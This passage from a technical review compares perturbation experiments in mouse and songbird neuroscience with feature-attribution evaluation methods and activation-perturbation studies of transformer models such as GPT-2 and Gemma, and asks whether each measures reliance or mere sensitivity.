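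Neurons in the barrel cortex of awake mice fire precisely timed spikes when the mice use their whiskers. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) trained mice to find a pole with a single whisker and filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames per second. They recorded from 31 neurons in the part of layer 4 that receives signals from that whisker. About 71% of the spikes came in short windows after a touch that made up only 15% of the time the mice spent exploring.

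To measure noise, Hires and colleagues used the *Fano factor*, the variance of the number of spikes divided by its mean. It equals 1 if spikes occur at random at a steady rate. When they counted spikes over whole trials, it was 6.57. It fell to 0.73 when they counted only spikes in the 10-millisecond window after each touch in which the response was most regular, and to 0.54 when they also compared only touches of similar speed and force. Much of the apparent noise came from the mice touching the pole differently each time.

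Hires and colleagues describe the responses as almost noiseless because these values are close to the theoretical minimum. But a neuron can be at the minimum and still respond unpredictably. If it fires once on half of the touches and stays silent on the rest, its Fano factor is 0.5, the lowest possible for that average, even if a coin toss decides which touches it fires on. A low value therefore shows only that a neuron rarely fires twice on the same touch. The spike timing is better evidence that the responses are reliable. Hires and colleagues combined the recorded spike trains into simulated groups of neurons and found that 15 neurons were enough to detect 95% of touches within 10 milliseconds.

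The layer 4 results mostly don't refute the argument for a rate code, because a touch is the kind of sudden stimulus that London and colleagues excluded. London and colleagues also measured amplification in layer 5, where Hires and colleagues found a much looser link between spikes and touch. Only 24% of layer 5 spikes fell in the touch windows, which covered 19% of the time. Hires and colleagues suspect that layer 5 neurons receive many other inputs that nobody recorded, so their spikes may be less random than they look. Still, the layer 4 results show that amplification measured in one part of the cortex under anaesthesia can't establish how noisy the cortex is in general. Hires and colleagues also say it is unknown whether or how the brain uses the precise timing they found.

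### Identifying the stimulated neuron

If activity soon stops showing which spike disturbed it, it should be hard to tell from other neurons' activity where the disturbance began. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues tested this in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice (*Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, 2026). They made some neurons sensitive to light, then used a holographic beam to make one neuron at a time fire a few extra spikes over a tenth of a second while they imaged 100 to 300 of its neighbours. They stimulated 54 neurons, about 100 to 150 times each.

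About 15% of the other recorded neurons fired significantly more, and fewer than 1% fired significantly less. With the statistical threshold Ribeiro and colleagues used, chance would produce about 2.5% in each direction. Neurons in this layer connect directly to only 5 to 8% of their neighbours, so the effect must have reached many of the responding neurons through other neurons. The response grew roughly as the number of added spikes raised to the power of 0.28, so seven spikes had only about 1.7 times the effect of one.

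Ribeiro and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. In experiments with up to ten candidates, the classifiers were right about 60% of the time, compared with 10 to 25% for guessing. The information was spread across many neurons, since accuracy fell to chance only after they removed between 10% and 70% of the most informative ones, depending on the experiment. But accuracy dropped quickly once the stimulation stopped. This fits London and colleagues' claim that networks rapidly lose information about a disturbance, though here it lasted long enough that another brain area could respond.

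Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the cortex uses this sensitivity to detect unexpected events, but the decoding results don't show that it does. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, and no brain area is known to do anything similar. The mice also had no task, so the experiment couldn't test whether losing the information would impair their performance.

A behavioural test comes closer to showing use. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* mentions Houweling and Brecht's finding that rodents can detect when an electrode makes a single neuron in the barrel cortex fire a rapid burst. The burst must therefore reach the circuits that control behaviour. But because the burst was artificial, this shows only that the neuron can influence behaviour, and the animals might do just as well at their ordinary tasks without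 it.

### Permissive and instructive areas

Silencing a brain area may also stop the areas it connects to from working properly. This complicates its use as a test of reliance, although it looks like a better test because it takes something away from an animal that is performing a task. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect in two species and cited London and colleagues' result as a reason to expect it.

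Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats can still do this after permanent damage to the motor cortex, which helps control movement. But when the team temporarily silenced a small part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats performed very badly. One rat went through both procedures. It failed when its motor cortex was silent but performed normally ten days after surgeons destroyed the area, without any practice in between.

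Zebra finches showed the same pattern in their singing. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with an injection, adult birds produced something like the babbling of young ones. The same injection slightly above Nif had no effect. After permanent damage to Nif, however, the birds sang almost normally as soon as they started singing again, two days later.

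To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC collapsed immediately, and the birds' first songs were often badly degraded. Over the next hours and days, both returned to normal. In a computer model, neurons that adjusted their own firing thresholds after losing input from Nif recovered in much the same way.

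Otchy and colleagues call an area *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and the rest of the system lacks. An area is *permissive* if the behaviour needs its activity but not its information. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input exceeds 5.5. One input is a signal that is either 0 or 1, and the other is always 5. Silencing the constant input, which carries no information, stops the neuron from firing. If the neuron then lowers its threshold to 0.5, it responds to the signal as it did before.

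Replacing the constant input with its value from another occasion would have had no effect, because the value is always 5. Such a swap removes the information in an input but keeps the usual level of activity. Silencing removes both and may push other neurons into a state they never normally reach, a problem that also affects experiments on transformers.

### Silencing the visual cortex in three stages

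A lesion that leaves behaviour intact doesn't prove that the area was only permissive, because another area may have taken over its function through learning. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, cite a barrel cortex study in which animals recovered from lesions within about two days, but only through experience with the task. The recovery could be learning rather than the kind of automatic adjustment seen in HVC.

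They designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations, using 13 mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. First they used light to silence V1, the main visual area of the cortex, on a third of the trials. Then they silenced it throughout every session for six days, and finally returned to silencing it on a third of the trials.

| Stage | If V1 is permissive | If V1 is instructive | Result |
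|---|---|---|---|
| Brief silencing | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Continuous silencing | Recovery as other areas adjust | Recovery if another area takes over | Substantial recovery |
| Brief silencing again | Little effect | Worse if the mice rely on V1 again | Worse |

In the last stage, brief silencing made the mice worse again on the first day. It should no longer have mattered if the recovery had come from a lasting adjustment elsewhere. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and that mice use it by default, with other areas as a backup. If brief silencing had had no effect, the result would have been ambiguous, because mice that had permanently switched to another area would also have been unaffected.

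It seems unlikely that other areas adjusted during each long session and went back to normal overnight. If they had, the mice should have done badly at the start of every session, but Quintana and colleagues found no sign of this in the first fifth. Sessions lasted nearly an hour, so this test could have missed an adjustment that takes only a few minutes. But such a fast adjustment also seems unlikely, because the mice hadn't clearly recovered by the end of the half-session in which continuous silencing began.

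### When silencing has little effect

Conversely, an area may matter even if silencing it has little effect. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision making*, silenced part of the parietal cortex in monkeys as they made decisions about what they saw. The monkeys' choices became biased, but the bias faded within about 30 minutes even though the silencing continued, and it was smaller in later sessions. An experimenter who averaged over long sessions might have found almost no effect.

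Compensation may even be immediate. In *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) modelled networks with closely balanced excitation and inhibition. When some neurons die or fall silent, the others instantly change their activity to preserve the signal, without any learning. Silencing neurons therefore hardly affects the output until so many are lost that the balance breaks down, even though the silenced neurons had been helping to represent the signal.

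*Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning* examines what determines the size of inactivation's effect in recurrent networks trained to make simple perceptual decisions, where researchers can inspect every unit. The size depended on how silencing changed the network's phase plane, a map of the direction in which its state moves from each point. Suppose a network has one stable state for "left" and another for "right". If silencing some units only shifts these two states slightly, the network will make nearly the same decisions as before. If silencing the same number of other units removes the "left" state, the network will answer "right" every time.

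Silencing had weaker effects in networks that spread the computation over several pathways, because the undisturbed pathways could compensate. Networks that kept learning from feedback while some of their units were silent could also recover. To account for this, the study introduces a Functional Integrity Index, which measures how much silencing has altered the network's computation and predicts how much its decisions will worsen. The index is much easier to compute for an artificial network than for a brain, where researchers record only a small fraction of the neurons. But losing a permissive input, like the constant 5 in the earlier example, would presumably also change the index a lot, so it can't replace a test that removes a unit's information while keeping its activity at a normal level.

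## Attribution methods tested against known answers

Attribution methods score how much each input feature mattered to a network's output. Since 2018, researchers have tested these methods by randomising a network's connections, retraining it without some of its inputs, or setting every weight by hand. Most of the popular methods failed at least one test. Some of the tests were also unreliable because, like many of the methods, they measured a feature's importance by the network's response to a disturbance.

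### Gradients, paths and replacements

Let f(x) be one output of a network, such as its score for "cat", and let xᵢ be one feature of the input x. The simplest attribution is the gradient:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass and requires only that the network be differentiable at the input x. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate the gradient's main weakness with a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

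*Integrated gradients* avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, often a black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

By the chain rule, the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. In the example, a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1. The method needs a baseline that represents the absence of the feature, and a network that behaves sensibly on the blended inputs between the baseline and the actual input.

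*Occlusion* needs no slopes. It replaces one feature and records the change in the output:

oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

The replacement can be a fixed value or a random one from the data, in which case the researcher averages over many draws. SHAP, a widely used method related to occlusion, also averages over which other features are already missing. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method depends on choices like these and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

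The methods respond differently to amplification. In the earlier function x + 0.01 sin(10000n), n adds only a tiny, fast ripple, yet the gradient is 1 for x and up to 100 for n. If x is 0.5 above its baseline and n is about 3 above its own, integrated gradients and occlusion both give far more sensible scores of 0.5 for x and at most 0.02 for n.

But programs approximate the integral by a sum, often of only 20 or 25 gradients. With 25 gradients, the score for n would typically be off by about 40, because the gradients sample a ripple with thousands of cycles almost at random. An accurate sum would take more than 10,000 gradients. The researcher can notice the problem because the scores no longer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

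Occlusion has a different problem in a network that scrambles its inputs. Suppose changing any of the 200 temperature readings produces an unrelated forecast. Replacing a reading once then gives it a large but arbitrary score. Averaging over many replacement values gives every reading the same score, which is the original forecast of 12 degrees minus the network's average forecast.

### Infidelity and its circularity

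To compare attributions without knowing the right answer, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined two measures. *Infidelity* is the error an attribution makes when it is used to predict the network's responses:

INFD = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of scores and I is a random perturbation drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. The term I · φ multiplies the change in each feature by its score and sums the results, as if the network were linear.

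Their other measure, *max-sensitivity*, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

SENS = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Low max-sensitivity is no use on its own, because an explanation that gives the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero.

Infidelity depends on the choice of the perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the perturbation changes one feature at a time by an ever smaller amount, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. If the perturbation instead sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution corresponds to occlusion. Each score then has only one response to match, so infidelity can be zero however erratic the network is. An attribution for the scrambling temperature network could therefore have zero infidelity without identifying any reading that the forecasts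 rely on.

This makes infidelity circular as a test of reliance. An attribution scores well if it accurately describes how the network responds to I, even when those responses come from amplification. Whether it also shows what the network relies on depends on I.

Current practice is still circular. A common test removes pixels from an image in order of their attribution scores and records how fast the network's confidence falls (*deletion*), or adds them to an empty image and records how fast it rises (*insertion*). *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for these confidence curves. It scores them with two kinds of perturbation because the results are known to depend on such settings. A method optimised this way should do well on the test, but that is weak evidence about what the network normally uses.

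### Unstable explanations and unstable outputs

An explanation can be unstable while the output barely changes. In the ripple function, moving n from 0 to π/10000 leaves the output exactly the same but flips n's gradient from 100 to −100. Conversely, the function 1000x is very sensitive to x, but its gradient is 1000 everywhere, so the max-sensitivity of the gradient explanation is zero.

Nielsen and colleagues want explanations to stay the same under small changes that don't affect the network's decision, and to change when an attack alters the decision. That is reasonable for explanations meant for people, but an explanation that fails this requirement may still be accurate. For example, an explanation that reports the ripple's slope changes under a small perturbation because the slope itself changes sign.

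SmoothGrad, which averages the explanation over noisy copies of the input, often helps. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it reduced the max-sensitivity of gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Infidelity fell because their test used large perturbations, whose effects the gradient at a single point predicts badly.

To test how stable a network's explanations were, Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, added small random noise to MNIST and CIFAR images and measured how much the gradients changed. These changes were only weakly correlated with how evenly the network's Jacobian stretches inputs in different directions, and on MNIST the correlations varied between training runs. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Katende penalised extreme stretching during training.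 A measure of how much the attributions shifted under perturbation fell from 220 to 51, while the evenness measure barely changed, from 3.101 to 3.102.

The weak link makes sense, because the Jacobian measures how fast the output changes, whereas the stability of a gradient depends on how fast the Jacobian changes. Katende states a theorem that would bound the change in a gradient explanation by a stability index built from the Jacobian and similar matrices. The bound fails for f(x) = |x|, which a very small network can compute, because the slope is never steeper than 1 but jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Researchers therefore have to measure the stability of a network's explanations separately from how strongly the network amplifies perturbations.

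Explanations can also change when somebody retrains the network. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can order all of them, match each trained model and stay the same after retraining. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They recommend averaging feature scores across at least 25 models and reporting ties. That gives a stable answer about the data, but a ranking that flips after retraining isn't necessarily an error, because one credit model may really rely on income and its retrained version on the ratio of debt to income.

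### Randomising the weights

If an explanation stays the same after a network's learned weights are destroyed, it can't describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test explanations in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. After each stage, they compared the new explanations with the originals.

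Gradients changed, as they should, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps throughout. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. However, the rank correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The integrated gradients of these networks still showed the shape of the digit, so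 a viewer could have mistaken them for genuine explanations.

Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on these tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that infidelity rose sharply once two or three layers were randomised but max-sensitivity hardly changed, so an explanation can be about as stable for a partly randomised network as for a trained one.

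A gradient in an amplifying network also passes the test easily. If small changes to the weights completely change the gradient, randomizing the weights certainly will too. The test can reject explanations that don't depend on the network, but it can't distinguish a description of the network's instability from a description of what it relies on.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, a network's accuracy may also fall simply because a photograph with thousands of grey dots looks unlike anything the network saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered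 images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark removes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every training and test image, then trains five new networks on the modified data. If the method has identified the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

| How ROAR chose the 90% of pixels to remove | Accuracy after retraining |
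|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Squared gradients, averaged over 15 noisy copies | 11.1% |

The three basic methods did worse than chance, partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed scores, which puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom. Squaring the scores made the methods slightly better than chance, but combining squaring with averaging improved them much more.

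That success is hard to reconcile with the mathematics in earlier sections. The average of squared gradients is a local version of the derivative-based measure, which would rank the useless ripple far above x. The method may succeed because it tends to remove whole objects. If it removed scattered pixels instead, their neighbours would supply nearly the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, have a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, which would favour methods that mark large connected areas.

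ROAR also measures something other than reliance, as a toy example from Hooker and colleagues shows. They generated data with 16 features, all of which contained a shared noise signal and four of which also contained the answer. They removed the other 12 features first, which they considered the worst possible order. The accuracy of a linear model soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until they began removing the four informative features.

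A linear model fitted to all 16 features gives weight to the 12 uninformative ones because they help it subtract the shared noise. The original model therefore did rely on them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected that reliance. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. Hooker and colleagues count the result with retraining as a success for ROAR, but ROAR measures whether a new network can do without the features, which is the problem Fisher and colleagues identified with retraining.

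### What completeness can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They call a method linear if it treats each feature separately when the network's output is a sum of single-feature functions.

An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(x) − f(x′), however f behaves near x. Suppose the baseline x′ is 0 and x is 1. One function rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another climbs to 1.5 halfway along and then falls back to 1. Both give the feature a score of 1, but a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for networks flexible enough to contain such bends, no rule based on the score can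 be guaranteed to beat random guessing about the network's behaviour near x.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so the researchers also tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in nearly all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

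These questions concern influence rather than functional reliance. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient gives the correct answers for very small changes, but not that it identifies what a network relies on. Their results also show that a method may not give the correct answer to either question even if its attributions add up to the output.

### A network with known answers

A researcher can avoid guessing the right attribution by designing the network, but designing only the data isn't enough. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge.

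They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, identifies the most common colour in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. Its first part detects a few exact colours, and the rest counts the pixels of each one. Every pixel in a patch matters equally, and background pixels add nothing to any count.

An attribution passed if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rises when the attribution gives credit to the relevant pixels and falls when it gives credit to others. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 in each colour channel. They failed when the baseline was pure black, the usual default. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer.

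Zhang and colleagues could also make the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do. In this mode, any colour other than the background and target colours activates extra channels with random connections to the counting part. Changing a background pixel by one step out of 255 can then change the output, although background pixels contribute nothing in the images the network was built for. The output can therefore be sensitive to pixels that the network does not rely on for its task, even without chaos.

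They then ranked attribution methods using perturbation tests and measured how well each test's ranking correlated with the correct one. With the unpredictable channels switched on, the rank correlation was 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the summed scores of a group of pixels match the effect of removing it. With the channels off, the correlations rose to 0.42 for insertion, 0.61 for deletion and 0.81 for Sensitivity-N. Insertion was therefore almost no use for ranking the methods when inputs were unfamiliar, and only moderately good otherwise.

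The network was hand-built and convolutional, so the exact numbers may not hold for trained networks or transformers. But there is similar evidence from time series. Baer (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined tests that replace the important time points with uninformative values such as zero. Its follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), used artificial data and found that these tests often scored the attributions for one class higher when comparison with the known answers scored the other class's higher. This may be because zero looks more like one class than the other.

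The data in that follow-up contained no complex patterns over time. A harder test would be to plant a known cause early in a long sequence and give the sequence to a recurrent network or a state-space model, which is a related design with a simpler rule for updating its state. Differences can grow over many steps in these networks, so the distinction between amplification and reliance should matter most there.

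### The case for realistic replacements, and its cost

Much of this trouble comes from perturbations that are tiny or strange. A defender of perturbation tests can reasonably propose measuring model reliance instead. This measure averages over the data and takes its replacement values from other examples, so no pixel is given a colour the network has never seen.

An experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports this view. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. They confirmed this by testing each network with only one half of the image. They then showed 16 people explanations and asked which half the network had used. People answered correctly 88% of the time with attributions fitted to the removal of a whole half, and 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, integrated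 gradients or SmoothGrad. The perturbation removed exactly the regions people were choosing between, and researchers can rarely match a perturbation to their question so closely.

Realistic replacement takes far more computing than gradients. For 1,000 temperature sequences, gradients need 1,000 backward passes. Replacing each of the 200 readings in every sequence once takes 200,000 runs, and replacing each one 100 times takes 20 million. The result is also an average over the data, so it can't explain one particular forecast.

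Checking a single prediction thoroughly can be even more expensive. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that if a network's slope is at most L, then n random trials detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When L is 1, five trials give a 92% chance of finding an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05. When L is 1,000, a 90% chance takes about 5,800 trials. The number of trials also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and was roughly 20,000 in an example with ten pixels and L equal to 1. Strong amplification therefore makes an exhaustive search for influence impractical, though averaging over ordinary replacements doesn't require finding the steepest spot.

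When features are correlated, ordinary swaps can create combinations that never occur. Replacing a day's temperature only with values that fit the neighbouring days avoids this, but it can give credit to features the network ignores. If a network uses only Monday's temperature, Tuesday's still helps to predict its output, because the two are usually similar. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that, for this reason, the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations can give large scores to completely irrelevant features.

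Replacing one feature at a time can also miss reliance on information that several features share. If a network averages ten nearly identical readings, changing one of them barely affects the forecast. To detect the reliance, a researcher has to replace all ten together, but a researcher who doesn't know which readings belong together has 2²⁰⁰ possible groups to try.

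## Perturbing the internal activations of transformers

Researchers perturb a transformer's internal activations to find out how it arrives at its answers. Here too, the main difficulty is choosing a realistic replacement. Trained transformers damp many small changes to their activations, so a weak response can be as misleading as a strong one. Larger changes can push the model into states it never reaches on its own.

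### Patching and pushing

*Activation patching* means replacing an internal activation with one from another run and observing the output. Liu and Chen (2026) apply it to grammar in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. A language model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" and "The key near the cabinet" with "is". To find out where the model stores the number of the subject, a researcher runs the model on the singular phrase and saves the residual-stream vector of "key" after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on the plural phrase, replaces the vector for "keys" at the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now prefers "is", the vector at that layer influences the choice of verb.

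Patching replaces an activation with a value that the model produces on ordinary inputs, similar to the swaps that define the total Sobol index and model reliance. This makes patching a better test of reliance than a very small perturbation.

A *directional perturbation* instead adds a vector of a set length to the activation x:

x → x + αd

Here d is a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and α is the length of the push. To measure the effect, researchers usually compare the next-token probabilities before and after the push, p and q, using the *KL divergence*:

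KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all tokens. If a model gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10%, and the push makes them equally likely, the KL divergence is about 0.37. For short pushes, the divergence grows with the square of α. It has no linear term because it is zero without a push and cannot be negative.

Researchers then rank directions by how much perturbing them changes the model's output, and infer from this how much the model relies on each one. They assume that perturbing directions that matter more to the model's computation changes its output more on average. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) states this assumption explicitly.

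### The GPT-2 baseline dispute

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's *features*, the concepts it computes with. The sum never matches the original activation exactly, and the difference is the autoencoder's error.

In a March 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction errors seemed abnormally harmful, as if autoencoders systematically lost something the model relied on.

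Lee and Heimersheim questioned the comparison with random directions. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose they vary in only 77 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and the output is equally sensitive to all 77 and insensitive to the rest. A random direction has on average only a tenth of its squared length in the 77 dimensions. Since the KL divergence grows with squared length for short pushes, a push entirely within those dimensions has about ten times the effect of an equally long random one, whether or not its direction represents anything.

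To get a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6, at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text. They moved activations by up to 101 units, while two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. They compared five kinds of direction, some of which used artificial activations drawn at random with the same mean and covariance (the spread in every direction) as real ones.

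| Direction | Construction | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Every direction equally likely | No |
| Artificial difference | From the original activation towards an artificial one | Yes |
| Artificial mixture | From one artificial activation towards another | No |
| Real difference | From the original activation towards another real one | Yes |
| Real mixture | From one unrelated real activation towards another | No |

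The difference directions had larger effects than the mixtures, probably because moving away from the original activation partly erases it. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had found that pushes towards real activations changed the output sooner than pushes towards artificial ones, and took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to its own features. The gap between real and artificial activations nearly disappeared with mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim attribute the earlier result to subtracting the original activation, but this can't be the whole explanation, because both directions in that comparison subtracted it.

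Most of the anomaly in the autoencoder errors also disappeared when the errors were compared with the mixtures. At layer 6, the errors changed the predictions about as much as artificial mixtures of the same length did. At other layers, they sometimes had more effect than the mixtures and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim don't know why.

The errors still damage the model's predictions, but at layer 6 they do no more damage than other plausible changes of the same size. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, which is another reason why a random direction was a poor comparison.

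Lee and Heimersheim also found a problem for the assumption behind these experiments. Some autoencoders, called *end-to-end*, learn to preserve the model's predictions, so their directions ought to be especially important. But pushing activations along these directions had no more effect than pushing them along the directions of ordinary autoencoders, and often had less. They suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the whole space. They found larger effects for autoencoders that use fewer directions at a time. However, in a forum version of the report, Daniel Lee (2024) notes that those directions may simply line up better with the dimensions in which activations vary most.

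These tests also used features that were inactive in the text. Pushing the activations along such a feature's direction adds a concept that the text doesn't contain, so it can show that the concept would influence the prediction, but not that the model was relying on it.

### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel had also predicted that small pushes in any direction would have little effect on a real activation. The prediction follows from *superposition*, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Because of the overlap, each active feature slightly disturbs the others, and a model that computes with them needs some way to remove the interference.

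Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found the predicted pattern. They pushed the activation of the last token at layer 1 in steps of half a unit and measured the change after the final layer. The change was small at first and then rose abruptly. The rise was steepest after about 21 units when they pushed towards another real activation, and after about 26 when they pushed towards an artificial one. A typical activation is about 56 units long.

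The region of little change is called an *activation plateau*. Giglemiani and colleagues found flatter plateaus around real activations than around artificial ones. The plateaus were less pronounced even around artificial activations made by combining autoencoder features to imitate the sparsity and geometry of real ones.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they gradually moved the last token's activation from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. For dissimilar prompts like these, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly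 constant rate.

They concluded that the residual stream contains *stable regions*, each corresponding to similar predictions, with sharp boundaries between them. The digit classifier that Storm and colleagues studied had a similar structure. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the boundaries sharpened during training and were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models the output changed almost linearly, so the regions come from training.

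Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Google's Gemma. A later study did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also reports that the layers of language models draw activations into distinct basins, which separate natural activations from artificial ones with similar statistics.

### Pure directions and mixtures

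A plateau might reflect error correction that protects specific features, or a general tolerance of noise. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried to distinguish between these two explanations. A model that cleans up interference between features should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally strong push along a mixture of two.

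They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, until the change near the end of the model crossed a threshold. They did this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let x and y be a mixture's components along the two directions when it crosses the threshold, each divided by the amount needed when that direction is used alone. They fitted the curve

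|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

When p = 2, the curve is a circle, and mixtures take effect at the same rescaled distance as pure directions. When p is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so mixtures need a larger perturbation. An equal mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, a factor that approaches 1.41 for very large p.

The candidate features were *contrastive directions*, which are average differences between activations for sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the average p for these was 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62). Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave 2.28. Random directions and the main directions in which activations vary both gave 2.03.

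The most informative comparison used a *control perturbation*, which matches the tested change in size and plausibility but lacks its content. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the differences between randomly paired activations, just as they had done for matched pairs. The resulting directions gave a p of 2.05. Rotating contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered p to about 2. For contrastive directions, p was also above 2 in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the response.

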